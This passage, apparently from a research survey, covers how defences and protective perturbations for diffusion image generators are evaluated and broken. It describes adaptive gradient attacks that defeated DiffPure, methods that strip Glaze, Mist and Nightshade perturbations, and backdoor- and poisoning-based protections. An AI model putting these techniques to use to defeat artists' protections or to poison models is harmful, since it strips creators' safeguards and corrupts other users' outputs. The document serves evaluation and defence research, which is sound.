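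## How can one tell whether a defence works?

Researchers test a defence for an image classifier by counting correct labels, and they test concept erasure by counting pictures that contain the banned subject. Neither approach works for untargeted attacks on an image generator, because no single picture is correct, and a picture can be slightly blurred or only roughly in the right style.

Pictures also vary without an attack. The random seed sets the starting noise, and *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that changing only the seed moved one model's FID from 21.60 to 31.97. Some seeds regularly produced grey pictures or pictures with a border, which an observer could mistake for the effect of a perturbation.

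Results also vary by chance between training runs. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same image generator 25 times on the same data and sampled each copy with ten seeds. FID ranged from 33.59 to 35.69, and it varied 3.2 times as much between copies as between samples from one copy. They suggest treating any FID gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. This threshold is only a rough guide for personalisation, because the results of fine-tuning on a few photographs may vary more or less than those of full training.

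Results also depend on which people or artists are tested. In *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, Ye, Chen and Wang (2025) found that the same perturbation had very different effects on different people, mainly because DreamBooth is sensitive to its training photographs. Zheng and colleagues averaged their UDAP results over 100 people, which evens out much of this variation. The tests of PDM and CAT used only ten people or fewer from each dataset, so small differences in their results are weaker evidence.

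### What the usual measures miss

The CLIP score, which compares CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the picture, can miss real changes. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) reports that a new sampling method for LlamaGen, an image generator that isn't a diffusion model, raised its score for following detailed prompts from 43.7 to 48.9, while its CLIP score stayed at 25.95. CLIP is also closely related to the text encoder targeted by attacks on prompts, so asking a model from another family whether the picture shows what the prompt describes would be a more independent check.

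FID compares two sets of pictures. A classifier called Inception turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, and the program computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ for each set:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

Estimating the covariance reliably takes many pictures. Dufour and colleagues used 50,000 generated pictures, whereas Zheng and colleagues generated 80 per person. A covariance matrix from 80 pictures describes variation in at most 79 of the 2,048 directions. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed that FID from a finite sample is biased and that the bias differs between models. Using the same number of pictures for every defence therefore doesn't make the comparison fair.

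FID also depends on details that have nothing to do with the defence. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports that the versions of Inception in different software packages give different results. Dufour and colleagues cite earlier work in which resizing and JPEG compression shifted FID by as much as a typical claimed improvement, which is a problem when the defence itself is JPEG compression. Portraits are also a problem because Inception was trained on ImageNet, which isn't a dataset of faces. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID rates diffusion models' faces lower than human judges do. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) describes cases where visibly sharper pictures had a worse FID and more distorted ones had a better FID.

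LPIPS compares two particular pictures, $x$ and $x'$. A neural network computes features $\phi_l$ at several layers, and LPIPS adds up the weighted differences:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x')=\sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(\phi_l(x)_p-\phi_l(x')_p\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $p$ runs over the $N_l$ positions in layer $l$, and the weights $w_l$ come from human judgements of similarity. LPIPS is suitable for comparing a cleaned photograph with its original, or two edits made with the same seed. It is a poor guide to new pictures generated from a prompt, because a good portrait in a different pose would score badly.

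No-reference measures avoid this problem by scoring each picture on its own. BRISQUE and NIQE check whether the brightness of neighbouring pixels follows the patterns usual in natural photographs, and lower scores are better. LIQE uses a version of CLIP trained to judge quality, and higher scores are better. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned DreamBooth models on photographs of 50 people, with and without perturbations. The table shows some of their results. It includes PSNR, which measures how closely a picture matches a reference picture pixel by pixel, with higher scores for closer matches.

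| Training photographs | BRISQUE | LIQE | FID | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 9.8 | 2.92 | 200 | 9.2 |
| AdvDM | 3.2 | 1.04 | 344 | 8.5 |
| FSGM (a variant of Anti-DreamBooth) | −3.2 | 1.03 | 329 | 8.5 |
| PhotoGuard | 19.9 | 1.99 | 363 | 8.9 |

AdvDM and FSGM improved the pictures' BRISQUE scores, possibly because the texture these attacks leave resembles sharp natural detail, but LIQE and FID both got much worse. PSNR barely changed because it was already very low without an attack, as expected when there is no single correct picture.

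Studies of faces also count face detection failures and measure identity similarity by comparing face-recognition vectors for the generated and real faces. Both measures can miss a loss of quality that leaves the person recognisable. In the UDAP experiment, Mist raised detection failures only from 9% to 12% and lowered identity similarity from 0.63 to 0.51, but FID nearly doubled, from 142 to 273. A model that copied a training photograph would also do well on both measures.

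Human judges can assess content, quality and style separately. In a simple test, they see two pictures in random order, one from an unperturbed input and one from a cleaned input, and choose the better one. If cleaning works perfectly, they should choose each about half the time. With 200 independent comparisons, chance alone would rarely push the share outside 43% to 57%. Such studies are slow and hard to repeat exactly, so automatic measures are still useful for comparing many settings.

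### How much of the damage does a defence repair?

A raw score after cleaning means little without the scores for perturbed and unperturbed inputs. A simple way to combine the three is to calculate the share of the damage that the defence repairs:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{cleaned}-\text{attacked}}{\text{clean}-\text{attacked}}$$

A recovery of 0% means the defence did nothing, and 100% means it restored the score for unperturbed inputs. The formula works whether higher or lower scores are better. The table applies it to the results that Zheng and colleagues published for UDAP against MetaCloak, using face photographs from CelebA-HQ. SER-FQA measures face quality.

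| Measure | Attacked | Cleaned | Clean | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity similarity | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 83% |
| No face detected | 73% | 24% | 9% | 77% |
| SER-FQA | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 76% |
| BRISQUE | 47.4 | 30.4 | 18.4 | 59% |
| NIQE | 5.88 | 4.49 | 4.34 | 90% |
| FID | 404.8 | 264.8 | 142.4 | 53% |

Recovery of 83% for identity but 53% for FID suggests that the faces look like the right person again but the pictures as a whole still differ a lot from real photographs. Part of the gap may arise because identity similarity is usually averaged only over detected faces, which leaves out the 24% of pictures in which the detector found none. Multiplying the similarity by the share of pictures with a detected face lowers the identity recovery to 70%.

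FID's being a squared distance doesn't explain the rest of the gap, because taking square roots first would lower FID's recovery to 47% and widen the gap. This result might satisfy someone who wants a recognisable portrait, but probably not someone who wants photographic quality. Averaging the six percentages would hide that difference.

Recovery can be misleading when the attack did little damage. For UDAP against Mist, detection failures fell from 12% to 11%, compared with 9% for clean photographs. That is a recovery of 33%, but rounding alone could put the true figure anywhere from 0% to 67%. Recovery can also exceed 100%. After UDAP removed Anti-DreamBooth's perturbations, BRISQUE was 17.5, better than the 18.4 for clean photographs. This probably reflects the limitations of BRISQUE more than the quality of UDAP.

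Different measures can give opposite results for the same defence, so whether a paper reports success or failure can depend on which one it uses. When DiffPure cleaned photographs perturbed with Anti-Diffusion, identity similarity rose from 0.25 to 0.33, a recovery of 21%, but FID worsened from 258 to 356, a recovery of −85%.

### How purification fared against stronger attacks

All of these scores depend on the attack. A defence may do well against existing perturbations but fail against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The clearest evidence comes from purification for image classifiers, where researchers have repeatedly retested DiffPure since 2022.

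Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against attackers who knew about it, and reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The weakness of the test was in how it computed gradients. To choose a perturbation, the attacker has to work out how each pixel affects the final label by tracing the effect back through every denoising step. Storing all the steps takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues reconstructed them by solving an equation backwards, and the accuracy of the gradients depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

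Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, get around this with an attack that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so the program can store them all and compute the gradient directly. In their tests, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.4% with the older gradients to 46.8%, and that of GDMP, a related defence, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. The choice of attack also mattered. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, but 46.8% against plain projected gradient descent, averaged over several random draws of noise.

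A more extreme case is MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its designers reported 92.7% accuracy under attack. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found in *DiffBreak* that the guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives. Standard software leaves these out by default, so the original attack lacked them. When they used correct gradients and made 128 attempts per image, only 2.7% of images withstood every attempt.

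Randomness also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because the attacker optimises a perturbation against some draws of noise and the defence then uses a new one. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found a correlation of only 0.08 between perturbations optimised for two different draws. Averaging the attack over many draws produced a perturbation whose correlation with the best one for a particular draw was still only 0.17. When they used the same noise for the attack and the defence, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet.

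A real attacker can't usually know the noise in advance, so the fixed-noise result measures the purifier's underlying strength and not the risk in ordinary use. But an attacker may be able to try again. If a perturbed image fools a randomised defence 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) counted an image as safe only if it withstood ten attempts. By this standard, DiffPure's accuracy was 22.7%, against an average of 42.5% for single attempts. Their attack targets the draws of noise that share a weakness, because averaging over all draws can produce a perturbation that works well for none.

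Kassis and colleagues found errors in the gradients of several earlier attacks, including DiffHammer. After they corrected these errors, the standard attack did about as well as the specialised ones. They also tested a stronger defence that purifies many copies of an image and takes a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 17.2% to 39.5% with ten copies. They then replaced the usual pixel-by-pixel perturbation with smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise masks less effectively, and used LPIPS to limit the size of the changes. Against this attack, the majority vote no longer helped, even with 128 copies.

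| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, more accurate gradients | 46.8% |
| *ADBM*, full gradients and many random draws | 45.8% |
| Liu and Wei, same noise for attack and defence | 23.7% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues, ten attempts | 22.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues, ten attempts, corrected gradients | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues, smooth changes, majority vote | 3.1% |

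The tests used different classifiers and definitions of success, so the rows don't show a steady decline. But DiffPure did not change between the tests, and most of its apparent robustness came from weak attacks or lenient scoring.

### What carries over to image generators

Results measured on classifiers don't carry over to generators, because an attack on a classifier only has to push an image across the boundary between two labels, while an attack on a generator has to spoil a picture enough for somebody to notice. Wang, Fu and colleagues limit their conclusions to classification and say that other tasks need their own attacks.

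The reasons for the failures still apply. A purifier is a neural network, so an attacker can target it directly, as Yang and colleagues did with AntiPure. Kassis and colleagues expect the same weakness in purifiers for speech and video, because their argument depends only on how diffusion works.

An attack on UDAP could easily fail because its gradients are missing or poor, which would make UDAP look stronger than it is. UDAP may run for 100 rounds, each with ten steps towards noise and ten steps back, so an exact attack would have to differentiate through 2,000 uses of the denoiser. Each round also adjusts the latent code by following a gradient, so the attacker would need second derivatives, which were missing from the first tests of MimicDiffusion. Fine-tuning and generation then make the chain of computation even longer. Poor gradients may also explain the earlier failed attempts to build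 perturbations that survive DiffPure.

Repeated attempts may help the defender. An artist publishes a perturbed painting once, but a user who wants to imitate it can clean it several times and keep the best result. If each attempt has a 30% chance of working, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Repetition helps the attacker instead when an online editing service cleans every upload automatically, because the attacker can keep uploading the same picture.

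Purification can also protect a classifier without restoring the original image. Liu and Wei compared attacked CIFAR-10 images with their originals before and after purification. The average distance grew from 1.08 to 3.64 and structural similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.80, so purification changed the images more than the attack had. As noted earlier, such changes matter more for a generator than for a classifier.

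A "white-box" test gives the attacker full access to a model, but papers sometimes don't make clear which model. *Fragile by Design* (2025) tests purification in a white-box setting on the grounds that perturbations are strongest there. That is a good reason to give the attacker access to the generator, but an adaptive attack also requires access to the purifier and its settings.

### A test protocol

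A convincing test of a defence for an image generator could go as follows.

1. Run every input in four versions: unperturbed and perturbed, each with and without the defence. Use the same prompts and seeds for all four. The unperturbed version with the defence shows how much the defence harms normal use.
2. Repeat the test with several seeds and, if it involves training, at least three training runs. Report the spread between people or artists as well as the average.
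3. Use attacks on each part of the model that the defence claims to protect, including some designed to survive compression or cleaning. Test several budgets, because the strongest attack can change. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, SimAC was the most damaging at 4/255, while MetaCloak was ahead on most quality measures at 16/255.
4. Include one absurdly large budget. If the defence still seems to work when the attacker can replace the whole picture, there is a mistake in the attack.
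5. Vary the strength of the defence too. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* does this by running DiffPure with five settings between 10 and 250 steps.
6. Give the attacker the defence's code, weights and settings. Lee and Kim recommend computing gradients through the whole defence, or through a shortened version if memory runs out, and averaging them over random draws. A second run with fixed noise shows how much of the protection comes from randomness. If the defence has a stopping rule, attack that as well.
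7. Measure content, quality and style or identity separately, and check the main results with human judges. Report recovery for the most damaging attack, since an average over attacks can hide a complete failure.
8. Report the time and hardware that the defence needs, and repeat the main tests on a model with a different autoencoder and text encoder. The two versions of Stable Diffusion in the UDAP tests are too closely related to show whether the method works more widely.

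The protocol would take 650 hours on one graphics processor, not counting any adaptive attack. Four attacks at three budgets, plus unperturbed photographs, make 13 sets of inputs, and testing each with and without the defence doubles that to 26. For 50 people and three training runs each, that comes to 3,900 fine-tuned models, at ten minutes per model. A smaller first round could eliminate weak defences, but it should include the adaptive attack because DiffPure lost most of its apparent strength under one.

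### Is there a shared benchmark?

As of December 2026, no shared benchmark seems to cover all of this. The closest is DiffAdvPerturbationBench, the public code behind the comparison by Ye and colleagues. It runs eight protective perturbations on 50 people and 50 artists at several budgets, with the same training procedure and prompts for each. But it ranks the perturbations by how visible they are and how much damage they do, and the published comparison includes no defence against them. Yang and colleagues offer a benchmark for cleaning images before personalisation, but they also write from the point of view of someone who wants the perturbation to survive.

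*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reviews four lines of work that use diffusion models to attack or defend AI systems, and finds that each has its own vocabulary, benchmarks and assumptions about attackers. It proposes five common criteria: attack success, transfer to other models, number of queries, fluency of the attacking text, and ability to evade defences. None of these measures the quality of a generated picture, so the framework would need further criteria to show whether a defence had restored that quality.

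## What if the perturbation is there to protect someone?

In most experiments on cleaning and robust training, the perturbed pictures represent pictures that somebody wanted to protect. The perturbation is an attack from the point of view of the person training a model on them, but the painter or the person in the photograph sees whoever trains the model as the attacker. *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026), which perturbs photographs of faces, calls the person training the model the "attacker" and says of its goal that "worse generation quality implies better protection".

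Defences against bad prompts mostly avoid this conflict. A text encoder that handles "a blakc bicycle" correctly doesn't weaken anyone's protection, because people don't protect their work by misspelling other people's prompts. Concept erasure often benefits artists. The conflict arises with purification, retrained autoencoders such as CAT, and any denoiser that learns to ignore perturbations in photographs.

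### What the tools are for

A team at the University of Chicago released Glaze in March 2023 to disrupt style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes a model on an artist's pictures to generate new ones in the same style. The Glaze website describes artists who lose commissions and find poor copies online with their names still in the metadata. Glaze does little for styles the model can already reproduce well, such as Van Gogh's, because a forger can copy those without fine-tuning on the artist's pictures.

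Anti-DreamBooth and PhotoGuard are mainly for private individuals who want to stop strangers from generating fake pictures of them or editing their photographs. Degrading picture quality only partly protects these users, because a blotchy fake can still embarrass the person it shows. *PersGuard* (2025) notes that degraded pictures often still contain recognisable features, and *DDAP* (2024) criticises Anti-DreamBooth for disrupting texture without removing the person's identity. *Privacy Protection Against Personalized Text-to-Image Synthesis via Cross-image Consistency Constraints* (2025) instead tries to make the model learn a wrong identity. It perturbs a person's photographs as a group because personalisation combines them into a single identity.

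Nightshade comes from the team behind Glaze, but it attacks the developer's model. Its perturbed pictures teach a model false associations, for example that a hat is a cake, so it is a targeted attack, unlike the other three tools. According to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, a few hundred such pictures are enough. Tom's Hardware's *Nightshade Data Poisoning Tool Could Help Artists Fight AI* puts the number below 100 and adds that the effect spreads to related concepts, which makes the harm less specific.

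Many artists use these tools. By 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator interviewed by Scientific American, saw several would-be clients leave her waiting list and use AI-generated pictures that often resembled her work. She now runs each new picture through Nightshade and then Glaze. This can take hours, and she doesn't like the changes, which are sometimes visible. Newer methods such as PDM, by Park and colleagues, could remove most of the waiting.

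### Defences published as tests of protection

This conflict helps explain why a 2024 survey found no defences against untargeted attacks. Truong and colleagues classify AdvDM, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth as adversarial attacks, but note that people often use such attacks for good purposes, such as protecting copyright. None of the countermeasures they list makes a perturbed training picture usable again.

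Several methods for overcoming protective perturbations were already public when the preprint was posted in August 2024. IMPRESS and GrIDPure appeared in 2023. *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* and *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, by Hönig, Rando and colleagues, followed in June 2024.

Someone searching for ways to defend diffusion models could easily miss these papers because of their vocabulary. The full title of IMPRESS presents it as an evaluation of how well perturbations resist "unauthorized data usage", and the GrIDPure paper's title is a question about whether protective perturbations can safeguard personal data. Hönig and colleagues call the person training the model a "forger" and the methods that overcome protection "robust mimicry". Truong and colleagues don't say why they left these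 papers out, but the vocabulary is a likely reason.

The framing also affects what researchers test. Researchers studying fragility, as in the paper that introduced CAT, only have to defeat the existing tools, and may not check that clean pictures survive the treatment. Hönig and colleagues, for example, compare treated copies of protected art with untreated copies of unprotected art, but don't measure what the same treatment does to unperturbed pictures. These studies are therefore stronger evidence that protections fail than that anyone has made a model robust.

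### How well do the protections hold?

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of ten artists. For each artist, they treated 18 protected pictures with methods that mostly relied on widely available tools, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results. They generated pictures for ten prompts and asked people to compare each with one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. Five people judged each pair, once for quality and once for style. If the protection had no remaining effect, the judges should prefer the picture based on protected art about half the time.

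With the best single method, the median rate across artists was above 40% for each of the three tools. That is close to 50% but suggests that a little of the protection remained. When the researchers picked the best of four methods for every picture, the results for Glaze were indistinguishable from unprotected mimicry for most artists. This comparison gives the forger four attempts against one, but a real forger could also make four.

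Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to get around it. With an ordinary fine-tuning program, people preferred 30% of the pictures based on glazed art to those based on unprotected art. Hönig and colleagues calculated that Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. They attributed the gap to small differences between the fine-tuning programs used in the two tests, which an artist can't control.

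In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) had objected that IMPRESS had little effect on protected work by artists other than famous historical ones, whose styles the model had already learned. Hönig and colleagues therefore chose five historical and five contemporary artists. Their best method had a success rate of 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones. These similar rates answer the objection for their own method, but not for IMPRESS.

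The judges were online workers, because most of the artists the researchers approached didn't want to take part in a study that exposed the tools' limits. Artists might well notice differences that these judges missed. But customers who can't see the difference may still buy the imitation, so non-artists' judgement matters for artists' income. Protection also varied a lot between artists, and the tools give artists no way to check how vulnerable their own style is.

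After Hönig and colleagues contacted them, Glaze's developers ran their own tests and confirmed that the treatment had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They also found that it often damaged the picture, especially faces, textured paintings and work with strong contrast, because it discards part of the original along with the perturbation. They released version 2.1 in response. The team later added results from Hönig and colleagues' own code and acknowledged that it gave better pictures than the team's first reconstruction of it.

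A year later, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a program can learn to recognise these perturbations. Because the tools are public, anyone can use them to produce training examples. LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and flagged no untreated ones. It also removed the perturbations effectively, and a single model could recognise perturbations from several tools. Any widely used tool has this weakness if its perturbations have something in common, even if they look different on every picture.

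### Is weak protection better than none?

Hönig and colleagues argue that artists are at a disadvantage because they have to choose a perturbation when they publish a picture, while a forger can choose a method years later. Uploading a better-protected version doesn't help much if somebody has kept the old one. The researchers also fear that protection tools give artists a "false sense of security", so that they publish work they would otherwise have kept private.

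Glaze's developers disagree. They take the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, and reply that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. They say most artists understand this and will protect their pictures again as the tools improve.

This reading is somewhat too strong, since Hönig and colleagues say only that an insecure tool can leave artists worse off if it makes them less careful. The comparison with virus scanners is also imperfect, because updating a scanner protects the same computer from the next virus, while updating Glaze doesn't protect a picture that a forger has already downloaded.

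The developers have a better argument based on artists' circumstances. Many artists have to show their work online to earn a living, as an expert points out in Fast Company Middle East. If they would publish anyway, a weak perturbation takes some time to apply and slightly lowers picture quality, but it may deter a casual imitator. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the tools change what artists publish, and neither side offers data on that.

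Glaze's developers warn on their website that it isn't a permanent solution, and they link to the known attacks. But on the same page they tell artists that compressing a picture or adding noise won't break Glaze. Hönig and colleagues found that even simple treatments weakened the protection considerably, so an artist who reads only the reassuring part could easily expect too much of the tool.

Most people who publish ways around these tools say they want to help artists. Spawning, which runs a service for opting out of AI training, reported in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it had bypassed Glaze in less than an hour. It shared its findings with Glaze's developers. Hönig and colleagues also informed the toolmakers before publication. Foerster and colleagues describe their work as a call for better protection, and the LightShed website offers the code only on request and for research.

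Publishing a method can still help a forger who wouldn't have found it alone. Hönig and colleagues reply that their best methods use techniques older than the protections, so forgers may have been using them from the start. This argument is persuasive for simple treatments, but less so for a trained system like LightShed, which takes more skill to build. That may be why LightShed's makers restrict access to the code.

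### Models that keep reacting to protected pictures

Some researchers want to change the model itself to protect the owners of pictures. Kang and colleagues describe two such methods from 2025. GuardDoor fine-tunes the autoencoder so that a protected picture comes out as a fixed pattern, which makes a faithful edit impossible. APDM changes the diffusion model to block personalisation of designated subjects, so the protection is in the model rather than the pictures. *PersGuard* also builds protection into the model, using a backdoor, which is a hidden response triggered by a particular input.

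GuardDoor's training is roughly the reverse of CAT's, since it teaches the autoencoder to fail in a chosen way on perturbed pictures. The perturbation can be very faint because it only has to trigger a response the developer built in.

The difficulty is that anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it. Kang and colleagues showed this with their own version of the GuardDoor design, the more sensitive autoencoder mentioned earlier. A single pass of retraining was enough to remove the added protection. They therefore tried to make the protection survive such attempts, by simulating them during training. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\psi$ for the weights after a simulated removal attempt, the training objective is

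$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{before}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{after}}(\psi)$$

The first term makes the released model react to protected pictures and treat other pictures normally. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, does the same for the model after someone has tried to remove the protection.

The length of the simulated attempt mattered most. Simulating three to five training steps didn't help, because a real attempt soon moves the weights much further. The longer version runs a removal attempt over the whole training set once per epoch (one pass through the data), records how far the weights have moved, and starts its short simulations from there.

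The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 with pictures protected by Mist. The protection score compares edits of the protected and clean pictures, and a higher score means stronger protection. Reconstruction quality measures how closely the new autoencoder matches the original on unprotected pictures, and higher is better.

| Autoencoder | Protection at release | Protection after 20 epochs of attempted removal | Reconstruction quality |
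|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.225 | not tested | reference |
| Trained to react | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulations | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulations | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |
| With long simulations, second run | 0.734 | 0.495 | 26.3 dB |

The long simulations preserved most of the protection, but the second run, with identical settings, preserved noticeably less than the first. Quality also fell from 30.9 to 25.7 dB, which means the average squared difference from the original autoencoder's output became about 3.3 times as large. The loss would affect everyone who uses the model, including people who never handle a protected picture, so few developers would probably accept it voluntarily.

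The test was also fairly mild. The simulated attacker retrained only the encoder, although the method also changes part of the decoder, and nobody designed an attack specifically against the method. When the retraining continued beyond 20 epochs, edits of protected pictures turned into shapeless texture instead of the intended pattern. The score doesn't distinguish between these two outcomes, though either would frustrate someone trying to edit the picture. One of the 100 test pictures was never protected.

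A more basic limit is that Kang and colleagues assume the attacker can't obtain the original autoencoder. Anyone can obtain the one for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and putting it back would remove the protection without any training. So the method could help only with models that developers release solely in protected form. Kang and colleagues describe the result as a delay for an attacker using a single consumer graphics card, not as security. They also warn that the same technique could make a bias or a harmful backdoor hard to remove.

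Kang and colleagues also want models to support the tools that people already use, since artists can't easily reprocess everything they have published. But their experiment doesn't test this. A model trained to react to Mist may not react to a picture protected with Glaze. With APDM, someone has to tell the developer whom to protect.

### Consent and the developer's side

*My Art My Choice* (2023) bases its case for protective perturbations on three complaints: developers train models on artists' work without permission, artists receive no compensation, and no one is liable when models produce derivatives of the work. It offers its own perturbation tool for use until regulation is mature enough to protect creative rights.

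An opt-out list would be simpler if developers respected it. Spawning reported that its service had registered 80 million images within a few months. But Nightshade's makers, quoted by MediaNama (2024), say that trainers have ignored such lists and that nobody can verify or enforce compliance. Websites can also use a robots.txt file to tell automated programs to stay away, but according to Fast Company Middle East, this can block search engines too, which makes the artist harder to find.

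Nightshade's makers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that developers pay for licences instead, not to break models. DailyAI reports that some critics compare Nightshade to a cyberattack. Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI didn't respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked how they might react, according to a copy of its article published by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

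Developers have a reasonable concern, because a perturbation has the same effect whether or not the person training the model has permission. An agency might license a collection to a developer without knowing that some of the files are protected copies. An artist who wants to train a model on her own style but has kept only the glazed versions of her pictures would have the same problem. Nightshade can also harm people who had no part in collecting the data, such as a user who asks for a hat and gets a cake. In these cases, cleaning the pictures or making the model robust wouldn't override anyone's wishes.

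The law settles only part of this question. According to the University of Cambridge's article, copyright protects a specific expression and not a style, so an artist may have no claim against someone who imitates her style, even if she loses work as a result. Copyright may therefore not cover what Glaze tries to protect. Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, who lead the Glaze team, told Scientific American that artists will need clearer copyright law and new legislation in the long run. Kang and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as a sign of growing attention to copyright and individual rights, and argue that developers should share the work of protecting images, but they don't claim that the Act requires models to react to perturbations.

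Detecting protected pictures could serve both developers and artists better than removing the protection. A developer with a program like LightShed could leave every protected picture out of the training data, which would keep the perturbations from harming the model and respect the artist's evident wish. Because this filtering would cost little, it would put less pressure on developers to buy licences than Nightshade's makers hope for. It also wouldn't stop a forger who wants one particular artist's style, since that person has good reason to remove the perturbations and keep the pictures.
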